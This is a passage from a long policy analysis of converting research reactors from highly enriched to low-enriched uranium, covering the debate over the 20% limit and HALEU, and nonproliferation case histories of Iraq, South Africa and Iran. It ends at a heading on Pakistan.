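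Some weapon designers also thought others had exaggerated the danger. J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for decades, told Congress in 1984 that making a bomb was "far from as easy as some people have sometimes said" (quoted by Cosgrove and Read). Harold Agnew, a former director of the same laboratory, agreed that it was not easy, but thought that people who say a crude device is very difficult to make "are even more wrong" (quoted by the National Academies).

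Mueller's result depends heavily on the odds he assumes for each task. With a 90% chance at each task instead of 50%, the group succeeds about 12% of the time, and nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth. The tasks are also not independent. A group with the money and discipline to complete the first ten would probably do well at the rest, and one that failed to buy from one insider could try another. Pomper and colleagues overstate the opposite case when they write of a consensus that a well-funded and well-organised group could build a simple device, since Mueller and others disagree.

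The two sides are closer on what to do about it. Both consider getting the material one of the greatest obstacles, and removing HEU from a reactor makes it harder to get. The sceptics' argument bears more on how much money the effort deserves and whether it should take priority over work on other threats.

### Why 20%?

Conversion reduces the risk only if LEU is much less useful to a bomb-maker than HEU. The amount of uranium needed for a weapon rises smoothly as enrichment falls. Hafstad had chosen the 20% limit largely to preserve the reactors' performance, so the conversion programme needed a better reason to keep that limit.

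The reason was plutonium, which forms within days when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, so fuel with more uranium-238 produces more of it. The National Academies compare two 40-megawatt reactors. One runs on natural uranium, which is useless to a thief, but it makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon. The other runs on weapon-grade uranium and makes less than 100 grams of plutonium a year, but it needs about 30 kg of fresh HEU annually. The 30 kg figure is consistent with the 10-megawatt example above if the larger reactor's burnup is about 50%.

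The combined risk should be lowest somewhere between these extremes. *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) compares fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade, counting both the fresh uranium that a reactor needs and the plutonium that builds up in it. The National Academies conclude from such analyses that the risk is lowest at about 20% enrichment, and that 19.75% fuel also performs best of any LEU.

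The strength of this argument depends on who might misuse the fuel. Plutonium in spent fuel is mainly useful to a government, which can build a plant to extract it. If thieves were the only worry, there would be little reason to stop at 20%, because lower enrichment would simply be safer. Governments can also enrich the LEU further. According to the National Academies, a country with even a small enrichment plant could turn LEU fuel into weapon-grade uranium in a very short time. Conversion therefore protects best against thieves and against countries that cannot enrich uranium.

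The line could also have been set higher. In the early years, American and international planners considered 45% fuel as a halfway step for reactors that could not go straight to 20%. A proliferator starting from 45% fuel would need about a third as much enrichment work to reach weapon grade as one starting from 20% fuel, though the reactor would also have about half as much fuel to divert. Planners dropped the idea after better LEU fuels arrived in the late 1980s. By then, the original research reactor in Munich had become one of the few to use 45% fuel. Mark thought 50% fuel was worth considering, and the Department of Energy's scale of how attractive materials are for weapons has a step at 50%.

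### The dispute over HALEU

Until recently, few people outside the field cared whether 20% was low enough. Research reactors were almost the only users of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%, and they used little of it. Now many companies want to build small power reactors whose cores would each hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of it.

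Kemp and colleagues argued in *Science* in June 2024 that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon. One of them, von Hippel, has long advocated converting research reactors to LEU. The group estimated that several hundred to about 1,000 kg of 19.75% uranium could match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion. They think regulators exempted uranium below 20% from strict security partly because no single research reactor held enough to matter and nobody expected simultaneous thefts from several. The details of that decision are still classified. The group would limit power reactor fuel to 10–12%, or guard large quantities of HALEU as strictly as HEU.

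Even if they are right, conversion still makes a research reactor much safer. The early 5-megawatt reactors that Brown and Glaser describe held 20–30 kg of 20% uranium, so a thief would have to empty at least ten such cores to get several hundred kilograms. That much could build up in one reactor's spent fuel. The 10-megawatt reactor in the example would use at least 50 kg of 19.75% uranium a year after conversion, and its pond could hold 500 kg after ten years. But that uranium would be less enriched than when it was new, and a thief would have to move half a tonne of it and extract it from the fuel.

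Cosgrove and Read first object that the formula behind the estimate was meant for much more enriched material. They point out that it would also predict a large explosion from 6% uranium, which nobody treats as a practical weapon material. They also quote more of Mark's 1984 testimony, on which the *Science* article relies. Mark said that a bomb made from 10% uranium was "possible on paper to imagine", but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". This is much weaker than the article's summary, according to which he confirmed that such uranium is weapons-usable.

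Cosgrove and Read also object to the limit's effect on reactor designs. Kemp and colleagues write that a limit of 10–12% would have only modest economic consequences for many designs, but their source is a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read argue that the limit would rule out the smaller high-temperature reactors and force fast-neutron reactors to switch to plutonium, which could increase the proliferation risk. They do support a new official study of the risk, as long as it does not assume from the start that the limit should be lowered.

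The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional association, replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about research reactors, but it is weak evidence about power reactors with a hundred times as much fuel. The form of the fuel may matter more. In one new type of reactor, the uranium is sealed in tiny coated particles inside graphite balls. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* estimates that a thief would need about 150,000 balls, or two years' supply, for one weapon. It assumes 1,000 kg, the top of the range in *Science*, but even a third of that would be 50,000 balls.

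The American Nuclear Society also says that the international community set the existing definitions after careful thought about the real risks. The 1977 cable gives some reason to doubt this. It proposed to class uranium enriched to 10% or more as directly usable in an explosive, though American officials would accept 20%. The NRC's staff preferred 20% because domestic rules already used it, and complained that the cable gave no reason for the lower figure. Shea and Smith describe a discussion about consistency and convenience, with no new analysis of what uranium enriched to 10% or 20% could do.

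According to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, public reports from American national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in a weapon as impractical but not impossible, so stricter security seems easier to justify than a ban on the fuel. At present, HALEU does not fall into the top security category, no matter how much of it a site has. The rules for that category aim to prevent theft, while the rules for the second category aim to detect it early.

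The government has been slow to settle the question. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), answered the article in a letter to *Science*, which NNSA (2025) also published. NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that runs the conversion and take-back programmes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) that Hruby was "finalizing plans" to commission a study of HALEU's risks from the National Academies. No such study appears to have come out by late 2026.

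The use of HALEU keeps growing. In July 2026 the Department of Energy promised more of it to NASA, for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars, and to Radiant Industries, for a small reactor for the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). NNSA helps to supply the industry by downblending surplus military HEU (*DNN Sentinel*, 2026). HEU returned from foreign reactors could also be a source.

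## Case histories: Iraq and South Africa

Supporters of conversion want to keep HEU from governments as well as from thieves. In 1990 Iraq ordered its scientists to extract the uranium from safeguarded research reactor fuel and make a bomb with it. South Africa lost its American fuel supply in the 1970s, enriched uranium itself, and later used material from its dismantled bombs in its research reactor.

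### The fuel at Tuwaitha

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, so IAEA inspectors regularly checked its reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. The Soviet Union had supplied a 5-megawatt reactor, the IRT-5000. France had sold Iraq a 40-megawatt reactor called Osirak and a much smaller one, Tammuz-2. Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating, but Tammuz-2 and its fuel survived.

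*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) lists the fuel that Iraq later said it had planned to divert, with weights and enrichments from before the fuel went into a reactor. David Albright is a physicist who took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War.

| Reactor | Condition | Enrichment | Uranium | Fuel elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
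| Tammuz-2 | Fresh | 93% | 0.4 kg | 1 |
| Tammuz-2 | Slightly irradiated | 93% | 11.9 kg | 38 |
| IRT-5000 | Fresh | 80% | 13.7 kg | 68 |
| IRT-5000 | Highly irradiated | 80% | 13.5 kg | 68 |
| IRT-5000 | Highly irradiated | 10% | 87.8 kg | 69 |

The HEU totaled 39.5 kg, with an average enrichment of about 84%. It therefore contained about 33 kg of uranium-235 when new, somewhat more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The stock was small by the standards of the trade, less than 1% of what West Germany had received from the United States.

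Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, told Albright that in 1980 France offered Iraq a role in developing a French enrichment process. In return, Iraq was to accept a less enriched fuel called "caramel" for Osirak instead of the 93% enriched fuel in the contract, but it refused.

### A plan built around the inspection calendar

Iraq had a large secret weapons programme well before 1990. By its own account, it formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and aimed to have the first by the summer of 1991. But when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still years from producing enough HEU.

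The leadership then ordered scientists to use the reactor fuel for a bomb. Albright dates the order to mid-August, while Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the work began in September. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of weapons programmes, wanted a finished device within six months, by about the end of February 1991. The scientists were to recover the HEU from the fuel, further enrich some of the Soviet-supplied material, and convert the HEU into metal for the bomb.

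Inspectors visited every six months and were next due in November 1990. According to the IAEA's *Huitième rapport du Directeur général de l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (1995), a report to the UN Security Council, Iraq planned to start processing the fuel immediately after that visit and finish before the following one. The November inspection went ahead, and a British minister told Parliament a week after the IAEA's announcement of 27 November that the agency could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq (Hansard, 1990). The announcement was correct, but inspectors could not learn the government's plans for the fuel by counting fuel elements.

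The long gap between visits was probably due to the small size of the stock. Iraq's fresh fuel held about 11 kg of uranium-235, and the slightly irradiated French fuel brought the total to about 22 kg, just under the 25 kg that counts as one significant quantity. The total passed 25 kg only with the highly irradiated Soviet fuel, which is harder to use.

### How far the work got

Iraq never extracted any HEU. Albright reports that the recovery equipment was in place and tested by mid-January 1991, and that workers had begun to prepare one fresh fuel element. Iraqi officials gave the IAEA a later date, the end of January, which is hard to reconcile with the bombing that began on 17 January and wrecked Tuwaitha. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* notes that the coalition disrupted the project without knowing it existed.

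The enrichment part of the plan was much further behind. Iraq meant to build a small set of about 50 gas centrifuges, but the embargo imposed after the invasion cut off foreign parts and help. As of September 1995, IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of real progress in installing them. Hamza said that because the centrifuges were not ready, Iraqi scientists had also made calculations for a bomb that used the uranium without further enrichment.

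During the bombing, Iraq moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits in farmland. This surprised the inspectors who arrived in May 1991, but the Iraqis readily showed them the pits and helped them check the contents, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). All the safeguarded fuel was there. Albright treats the move as partial evidence that Iraq hoped to resume the project after the war. That is possible, but a government would have good reason to move radioactive fuel away from a site under air attack. Iraqi reports completed in May 1991 are stronger evidence, because they proposed installing salvaged and new equipment for the same work at another site, Al Tarmiya. Inspectors reached Al Tarmiya later that month without knowing about the proposal.

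### How the inspectors found out

Inspectors with unusually wide powers worked in Iraq for four years after the war without learning of the plan. They seized many documents in September 1991, but those on the main weapons programme stopped at May 1990. Iraqi officials explained the gap by saying that the invasion of Kuwait had halted nearly all the work of their atomic energy commission.

On 8 August 1995 Kamel left Iraq for Jordan. The Iraqi government, presumably expecting him to talk, invited the IAEA to Baghdad and said that he had ordered officials to withhold information. In talks from 17 to 20 August, Iraqi officials described the crash programme. On the last day they also announced that documents had been found at a farm that they said belonged to Kamel's family. The inventory listed about 689,000 pages, roughly 80% of them on the nuclear programme. With material handed over in the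 talks, the nuclear documents came to almost a million pages by December, according to the IAEA's *Letter dated 14 December 1995 from the Director General* (1995).

The IAEA called the crash programme a further breach of Iraq's safeguards agreement. Its inspectors learned of the programme through Kamel's defection. No other government is publicly known to have ordered the diversion of safeguarded HEU fuel from a research reactor, but Iraq's order might also have stayed secret if Kamel had not defected.

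### When could Iraq have had a bomb?

Published answers range from a few months to several years after January 1991. Part of the disagreement disappears once the different questions are separated.

The IAEA's 1995 report estimated that, if everything had worked, Iraq could have had enough HEU for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. This fits Iraq's December 1990 schedule, under which uranium would enter the centrifuges in July 1991 and stay in the process for three to six months.

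A bomb also needs a working design and other components. Iraqi specialists told the IAEA that they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992. Several inspectors thought it could have been ready by the end of 1991, or even by mid-1991. Albright, who reports their view, calls it highly uncertain because it assumes that Iraq would have solved its remaining technical problems. The inspectors did agree that Kamel's six-month deadline was impossible.

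Other estimates date the first bomb Iraq could have made from uranium it enriched itself, without using the reactor fuel. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) puts the first such bomb no earlier than late 1992, relying on Iraqi statements. Albright projects 1995, based on how the enrichment plants had performed. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, estimates that Iraq would most likely have had weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. By the two later dates, the reactor fuel could have saved Iraq two or three years.

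Some disagreement remains even about the crash programme. A 1998 forum report from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, said that assessments of how close Iraq was to a weapon ranged from months to three or four years. It attributed the spread to missing documents, inconsistent Iraqi accounts and officials who would not answer questions. The Iraqi specialists also had a motive to make the programme look slow, because they were trying to get sanctions lifted. The IAEA complained that they still tended to misrepresent their scientists' abilities.

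All these dates are later than Kamel's deadline, and nearly all are later than the inspection due in May 1991. If Iraq had let the inspectors in, they would probably have found the fuel missing before Iraq had a bomb. But the warning might have been short, and a government already at war might have kept the inspectors out. Safeguards were designed to give warning, and someone else would have had to act on it.

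### Opportunism or a long-standing plan?

Iraq denies that it considered using the fuel before the invasion. The IAEA's 1996 report finds the denial plausible because of the timing of the missile programme. If Iraq had always meant to divert the fuel and have a weapon by 1991, it would have needed a missile to carry the weapon by about then. But the missile in its long-term plan was not due until 1993, and work on a quicker alternative seems to have begun only in August or September 1990.

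Albright reports strong suspicions that diversion was part of the plan from the start, though no document supports them. The best argument for this is that Iraq originally aimed to have its first weapon in 1991, when it had no HEU of its own. But by August 1990 the plant at Al Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and was expected to produce its first 15 kg in 1992 at the earliest. Planners in 1988 could therefore have believed that the plant would produce enough HEU in time. The IAEA's interpretation seems more likely, although it assumes that Iraq's bomb and missile programmes were better coordinated than they may have been.

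If the IAEA is right, the case suggests that a government's intentions when it buys the fuel are a poor guide to the later risk. Iraq had kept HEU under safeguards for years without diverting it. The crisis changed what the leadership was willing to risk, and the material was already in the country.

Iraqi officials said that they also intended to enrich the uranium from the 10% Soviet fuel, but had not worked out the plan in detail. Iraq had other safeguarded uranium, enriched to about 2%. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the main enrichment effort, said that his plants might not have been ready to use it before January 1992, and perhaps not until 1993, too late for the crash programme. Iraq thus had immediate plans for its HEU but only vague ones for its low-enriched uranium, as supporters of conversion would predict. This difference depended on Iraq having no working enrichment plant, however,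 and 19.75% fuel would have been more useful to it than the 10% or 2% uranium.

One case cannot show how often a crisis would lead a government to do the same. Dozens of countries have held exported HEU, some through wars and coups, but few had a bomb programme that needed material.

### Removing Iraq's uranium

In April 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to hand over all its weapons-usable material to the IAEA for removal. A later resolution declared that Iraq no longer owned the material. Unlike later take-back programmes, the IAEA therefore did not have to bargain with the reactor's operator or offer replacement fuel.

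The fresh fuel was the easiest to remove. The IAEA hired the Soviet atomic ministry to take it, and the IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993) records a total of 11.3 kg of uranium-235. This matches Albright's table only if the one fresh French element is included, so some French-supplied uranium apparently went to the Soviet Union. The fresh and lightly irradiated material left Iraq in three shipments between November 1991 and June 1992, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

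The highly irradiated fuel took much longer. It sat in water tanks that staff had to top up as the water evaporated, and the IAEA's inspectors called the conditions primitive but safe. In November 1992 the IAEA asked several nuclear-weapon states to find contractors who could remove, process and dispose of the fuel. By the deadline three months later, only Russia had made an offer.

The contract, signed on 21 June 1993, gave Russia 20 months to fly the fuel out and reprocess it. Russia would store the recovered uranium for up to three years, unless the IAEA sold it sooner, and keep the radioactive waste permanently. An American firm, the Nuclear Assurance Corporation, cleaned and packed the fuel, and the Russian airline Touch and Go carried it, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1994). The equipment reached Habbaniya, Iraq, on 5 October 1993, and the second of two shipments left in February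 1994.

*U.N. Completes Removal Of Nuclear Material From Iraq* (1994) puts the cost of the removal at $25 million and says Russia would dilute the uranium for use in civilian reactors. All the irradiated HEU in Iraq weighed only about 25 kg before use, so the operation cost roughly $1 million a kilogram or more, even though there was no dispute about who owned the fuel.

### South Africa and the SAFARI-1 cut-off

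South Africa's 20-megawatt research reactor, SAFARI-1, is at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The United States supplied it, and it started up in 1965 on American HEU under international safeguards. Accounts date the end of American shipments to 1975 or 1976, depending on whether they count from the last delivery or from the refusal of the next one.

Washington had several reasons. South Africa had not signed the NPT and was building an enrichment plant that it would not open to inspectors. India's test in 1974 had made American officials warier of such countries, and apartheid made nuclear trade with Pretoria politically damaging. None of these concerns arose from any known misuse of SAFARI-1's fuel. President Carter's administration then made new supplies conditional on South Africa's joining the treaty and accepting safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of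 1978 turned the safeguards condition into a general rule for American exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

South African officials have said the cut-off made matters worse. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, argued that isolation can eventually push a government towards nuclear weapons. He thought South Africa had probably reached that point when the United States withheld fuel for SAFARI-1 and the Koeberg nuclear power station, and that the United States had little leverage left by then.

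South Africa began its enrichment program before it lost the American fuel, which rules out the simplest version of this argument, that the loss prompted the program. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the country's enrichment process to parliament in July 1970, construction of the pilot plant began soon afterwards, and its first stages were running by the end of 1974. South Africa mined a great deal of uranium and hoped to sell it in enriched form.

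The cut-off may still have affected how South Africa used the plant. Operators ran SAFARI-1 at reduced power to stretch the remaining fuel, and from 1981 they had South African fuel enriched to about 45%. The reactor gave the government a civilian reason to produce HEU, and the government no longer had an American supply to lose. But the plant's output was small, and uranium-235 used in reactor fuel was not available for bombs, so in that narrow sense the cut-off may even have slowed the weapons programme.

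The effect of the fuel cut-off on South Africa's decision to build weapons is harder to judge, partly because South African accounts differ on when that decision was made. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that it dated from 1974, before the cut-off. Stumpf described the work of those years as research on peaceful nuclear explosives and placed the move to a military deterrent in the late 1970s. De Klerk cited the Soviet threat in southern Africa, the build-up of Cuban forces in Angola from 1975 and South Africa's isolation. The fuel dispute was only one part of that isolation, along with the arms embargo and the wider reaction to apartheid. With so many pressures, this case alone cannot show whether continued supply would have changed the outcome. Iran, which also lost its American fuel, is another test of the argument.

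### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa built six bombs, each with about 55 kg of HEU, and had begun a seventh when de Klerk ended the programme. It dismantled them in 1990 and 1991 and joined the NPT in July 1991. Technicians melted down the uranium and stored it at Pelindaba, where the IAEA has safeguarded it since.

The treaty did not require South Africa to give up the material, and the United States could not demand it back as a supplier, because South Africa had enriched the uranium itself. A take-back programme based on origin covers only the American fuel supplied before the cut-off, some of which South Africa returned in 2011.

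South Africa used part of the stock to make fuel for SAFARI-1 and targets for medical isotopes, and became one of the world's largest producers of those isotopes. It keeps the exact amount left confidential. The journalists Douglas Birch and R. Jeffrey Smith, writing for the Center for Public Integrity in 2015, put the remainder at about 220 kg, enough for four bombs of the old South African design.

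South Africa's government has defended keeping its HEU on commercial and political grounds. It says that the uranium has peaceful uses, that the NPT protects the country's right to those uses, and that the material is adequately secured. It also objects to pressure from countries that keep far larger stocks of HEU, including in weapons.

The commercial argument once had some force. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that making isotopes with HEU was cheaper than with LEU, and that a 2005 American law eased HEU exports to isotope producers in Canada and Europe but not elsewhere. South Africa's competitors could therefore buy American HEU on easier terms, while South Africa had its own. The argument weakened as South Africa converted to LEU. SAFARI-1 has run entirely on LEU fuel since 2009, and the isotope producer moved to LEU targets over the following years.

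South Africa would not have to give up the uranium's value as fuel, either, because downblending keeps the uranium-235. If the 220 kg is enriched to about 90%, it contains roughly 200 kg of uranium-235. Von Hippel estimates that a 10-megawatt reactor needs about 10 kg a year, so this would supply the 20-megawatt SAFARI-1 for around ten years. The political objection is harder to answer with a trade, since it concerns who has the right to decide.

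American officials worry mainly about theft. In November 2007 two groups of armed men broke into Pelindaba. One group got past an electrified fence, reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee before escaping. South African officials treated the break-in as an ordinary burglary and said the HEU was never in danger. No public evidence shows that the intruders were after the HEU, but they got deep into a site that stores weapon-grade uranium. Birch and Smith report that President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 to press South Africa to remove or convert the material, and that Zuma refused.

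## Case histories: Iran and Pakistan

In the 1960s Iran and Pakistan each bought a 5-megawatt research reactor from the American manufacturer AMF, along with about 5 kg of weapon-grade uranium to run it. Both countries' relations with the United States later deteriorated, and both converted their reactors to LEU without American fuel. There is no public record of either country returning the HEU.

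### Two sales through the IAEA

The IAEA acted as middleman in both cases. The IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Pakistan* (1962) contains Pakistan's contract for about 5,775 grams of uranium enriched to about 90%. At the listed price of $12.285 a gram, the uranium cost roughly $71,000, and the US Atomic Energy Commission could waive part of that as a gift. Pakistan promised not to use the reactor, the fuel or any plutonium from it for military purposes and accepted up to two routine inspections a year.

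Iran's contract, which the United Nations (1967) published in its treaty series, was very similar. It covered about 5,585 grams of 93% uranium in some 31 fuel elements. NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)* gives the same weight, rounded to 5.58 kg, while the Oxford Research Group's *Chronology of Iran's Nuclear Programme, 1957-2007* gives 5.545 kg. The contract left the exact amount for the manufacturer to measure, which probably explains the difference. The contract also provided 112 grams of plutonium, in a neutron source for the reactor. The chronology mistakenly lists this as 112 kg, which would be enough for 14 bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kg each.

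Each shipment contained about 5.2 kg of uranium-235, the same figure that GAO took from American records for each country in 1982. That is about a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantity. If discharged at 35% burnup, the fuel would run a 5-megawatt reactor at full power for only about 300 days. Iran seems to have made its single load last more than 20 years, so it must have run the reactor rarely or at low power.

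### Iran turns to Argentina

Nikou (2010), in *Iran Primer*, dates the end of American HEU supply to the 1979 revolution. Iran had received one load in 12 years, so it mainly lost the chance to order another. It did not find a replacement supplier until May 1987, when Argentina agreed, after 18 months of talks, to supply a new core for $5.5 million. The new fuel would be enriched to 20% instead of about 90%.

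The IAEA was again a party to the transfer. The IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement of 9 December 1988* (1990) sets the amount at 115.8 kg of uranium in 80 fuel elements, under safeguards. A companion agreement of the same day, the United Nations' *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government of Iran* (1990), puts the enrichment at about 19.9%. Iran promised in it not to use the reactor or the fuel for nuclear weapons or for research on them.

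The Argentine elements averaged about 1,450 grams of uranium each, eight times as much as an American one. Most of that was uranium-238, but the uranium-235 also rose, from about 170 to 290 grams. To make room, the manufacturer replaced the uranium-aluminium alloy with a mixture of uranium oxide and aluminium, according to Iran Watch's *Teheran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)*. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff foresaw this change.

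Sources differ on when the reactor was converted. NTI gives 1987, the year of the contract, Nikou says that Argentina replaced the core in 1989, and Iran Watch says the conversion took place in the early 1990s. Iran Watch's date looks best, because the IAEA was still budgeting for expert help with the conversion in 1991 and 1992, and Nikou reports a delivery of fuel in 1993. She puts that delivery at around 50 pounds (23 kg), whereas the agreement specifies 115.8 kg. Her figure is probably the uranium-235 in the whole order, since 115.8 kg of uranium enriched to 19.9% contains 23 kg of uranium-235.

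### Secret experiments in the reactor

Conversion could not stop Iran from using the reactor's neutrons to make plutonium. Between 1988 and 1993, Iran irradiated 7 kg of uranium dioxide in the reactor without declaring it to the IAEA, and separated plutonium from about 3 kg of it. Iran later said it had produced 200 micrograms of plutonium. NTI's *Tehran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)* reports that the IAEA estimated about 100 milligrams, 500 times as much. The plutonium samples also did not match Iran's account of how it had made them, and in 2006 the IAEA said it could not exclude another source.

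In the same years Iran irradiated two samples of bismuth to make polonium-210, which can help start the chain reaction in some weapon designs. Iran said it was studying a type of generator that runs on radioactive decay. The IAEA was "somewhat uncertain" whether to believe this.

The quantities were tiny, and a bomb would need tens of thousands of times more plutonium. NTI puts the reactor's maximum output at 600 grams a year, so producing 8 kg would take at least 13 years. The experiments mattered because they taught Iranian scientists how to separate plutonium, and because Iran hid them. The experiments used natural or depleted uranium, which a reactor can irradiate whether its own fuel is HEU or LEU, and only better inspections could have caught them.

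### The failed fuel swap

By 2009 analysts expected the reactor to run out of its Argentine fuel within a few years. Iran was by then enriching uranium at Natanz, in defiance of the UN Security Council, but only to about 3.5%, and the reactor needed fuel enriched to nearly 20%.

On 1 October 2009, Iran met the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany in Geneva, where they outlined a deal. Iran would send about 80% of its enriched uranium to Russia, and the uranium would then go to France and return to Iran as fuel for the Tehran reactor. Negotiators agreed on a draft in Vienna later that month. The United States, France and Russia approved it, but Iran backed out because of opposition at home.

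In February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had produced 20% enriched uranium itself. In May Turkey and Brazil persuaded Iran to accept a similar swap, in which it would send 1,200 kg of 3.5% enriched uranium to Turkey in return for 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium for the reactor. This time the United States and the Europeans refused.

Nikou's figures show why the same 1,200 kg had become a worse deal for them. In October 2009 Iran had a stock of about 1,500 kg, so it would have kept only 300 kg, containing some 10 kg of uranium-235, much too little for a bomb even after further enrichment. By May 2010 the stock had grown to about 2,400 kg, and Iran would have kept 1,200 kg, containing some 42 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb once enriched further. American officials also suspected that Iran was trying to delay new sanctions, which the Security Council adopted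 three weeks later.

Iran then made its own fuel. In July 2010 it said it had 20 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, had begun work on fuel plates and would have fuel for the reactor by September 2011. It loaded the first home-made fuel in February 2012.

### Did the reactor's needs drive the enrichment?

The loss of American fuel is a weak explanation for why Iran began enriching uranium, though South African officials said that losing it had helped push their own country towards the bomb. The shah already wanted control over more of the fuel cycle in the mid-1970s, when relations with Washington were good. He sought a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, but President Ford would approve only a multinational plant, which Iran rejected. By its own account, Iran began centrifuge research in Tehran in 1988, a year after Argentina had agreed to replace the American fuel.

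Iran's case for enriching from 3.5% to 20% is harder to dismiss. The fuel shortage was real, and the reactor made medical isotopes. Iran announced the higher enrichment within four months of the failed talks in Vienna, and it did turn some of the 20% uranium into fuel. Because it had suddenly lost one supplier, it also had some reason to distrust a plan that required it to hand over most of its uranium before getting the fuel.

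But the swap would have met the reactor's need for fuel. The reactor had used the Argentine fuel at an average of 7 kg a year for about 17 years, so 120 kg would have lasted well into the 2020s at the same rate. If keeping the reactor running had been Iran's only aim, it would have had little reason to turn the swap down in 2009. By 2010 Iran was ready to accept the fuel, but it had also shown it could enrich to 20%, and Ahmadinejad said it could go higher.

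Enriching uranium to 20% greatly shortened the time Iran would need to produce a bomb. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to 90%, while reaching 3.5% takes about two-thirds.

The later stockpile is even harder to justify as fuel for the reactor. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 20% and about 441 kg enriched to 60%, as reported in NDTV's *In Bombed Facilities, Unstable Tunnels, US' Toughest Uranium Extraction Yet*. The 200 kg alone would last the reactor almost 30 years at its earlier pace, or eight years if it ran at full power most of the time. The reactor is designed for 20% fuel, so Iran would have to dilute the 60% uranium before using it there.

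The reactor probably determined when Iran began enriching uranium to 20% and gave it a respectable reason to do so, but Iran would probably have wanted the capability anyway. It is impossible to say how much longer Iran would have waited without that reason. Converting the reactor at least limited the enrichment level Iran could justify. If Argentina had supplied 90% fuel in 1993, Iran could have argued in 2010 that its medical reactor needed weapon-grade uranium.

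### The American fuel in Tehran

The HEU that the United States supplied is separate from Iran's own HEU and weighs about a hundredth as much. The last detailed public account of it, the Chicago Tribune's *U.S. provided nuke reactor and uranium* (2006), put it at about 10 pounds (4.5 kg) and reported that it was still at the reactor. Iran had used this fuel, but it was still highly enriched. American scientists told the newspaper that it had been in storage so long that a thief could probably handle it easily.

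They also thought the reactor's HEU was vulnerable to theft. An Iranian scientist, Morteza Gharib, had studied the reactor after a serious accident there in 2001 and found careless work, poor bookkeeping and badly trained staff, though he told the Tribune that management had since improved.

Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, said that the United States would like the fuel back but that stopping Iran's enrichment came first. These priorities were sensible, because the old fuel was about a fifth of what a bomb needs and Iran was building plants that could produce far more. But recovering the fuel then had to wait for an agreement on the much bigger dispute over enrichment.

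The Tehran reactor appears to have survived two rounds of attacks. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA said afterwards that the attackers had not targeted Iran's research and power reactors. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Three days into that war, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said there was no indication of damage to the Tehran reactor, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 10 March, the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) still described Iran as running it.

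The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June that IAEA inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since February. Nobody outside Iran had therefore checked the Tehran reactor or its old fuel for at least three months. No public report suggests that the fuel has been moved or stolen, but Iraq buried its reactor fuel in farmland under similar circumstances.

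Negotiators have been concerned with the uranium that Iran enriched itself. Grossi said in late April that most of Iran's HEU was probably still at Isfahan, where 18 containers were thought to hold about 200 kg, according to DW (2026). In May, two Iranian sources told Reuters that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had forbidden sending the HEU out of the country. One of them said that Iran might dilute it under IAEA supervision (Hafezi and Ayyub 2026, *Supreme Leader Says Enriched Uranium Must Stay in Iran, Iranian Sources Say*). The reported order was about Iran's own stockpile, but Iran seems very unlikely to return the American fuel while the order stands.

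The Arms Control Association considers the present risk of nuclear theft in Iran low, but thinks it would rise if the government collapsed. The old fuel would then be a greater concern than its small quantity suggests, because it has been cooling for more than 30 years and was last reported in central Tehran, while much of the 60% enriched uranium is probably in deep tunnels.

### Pakistan converts and doubles its power

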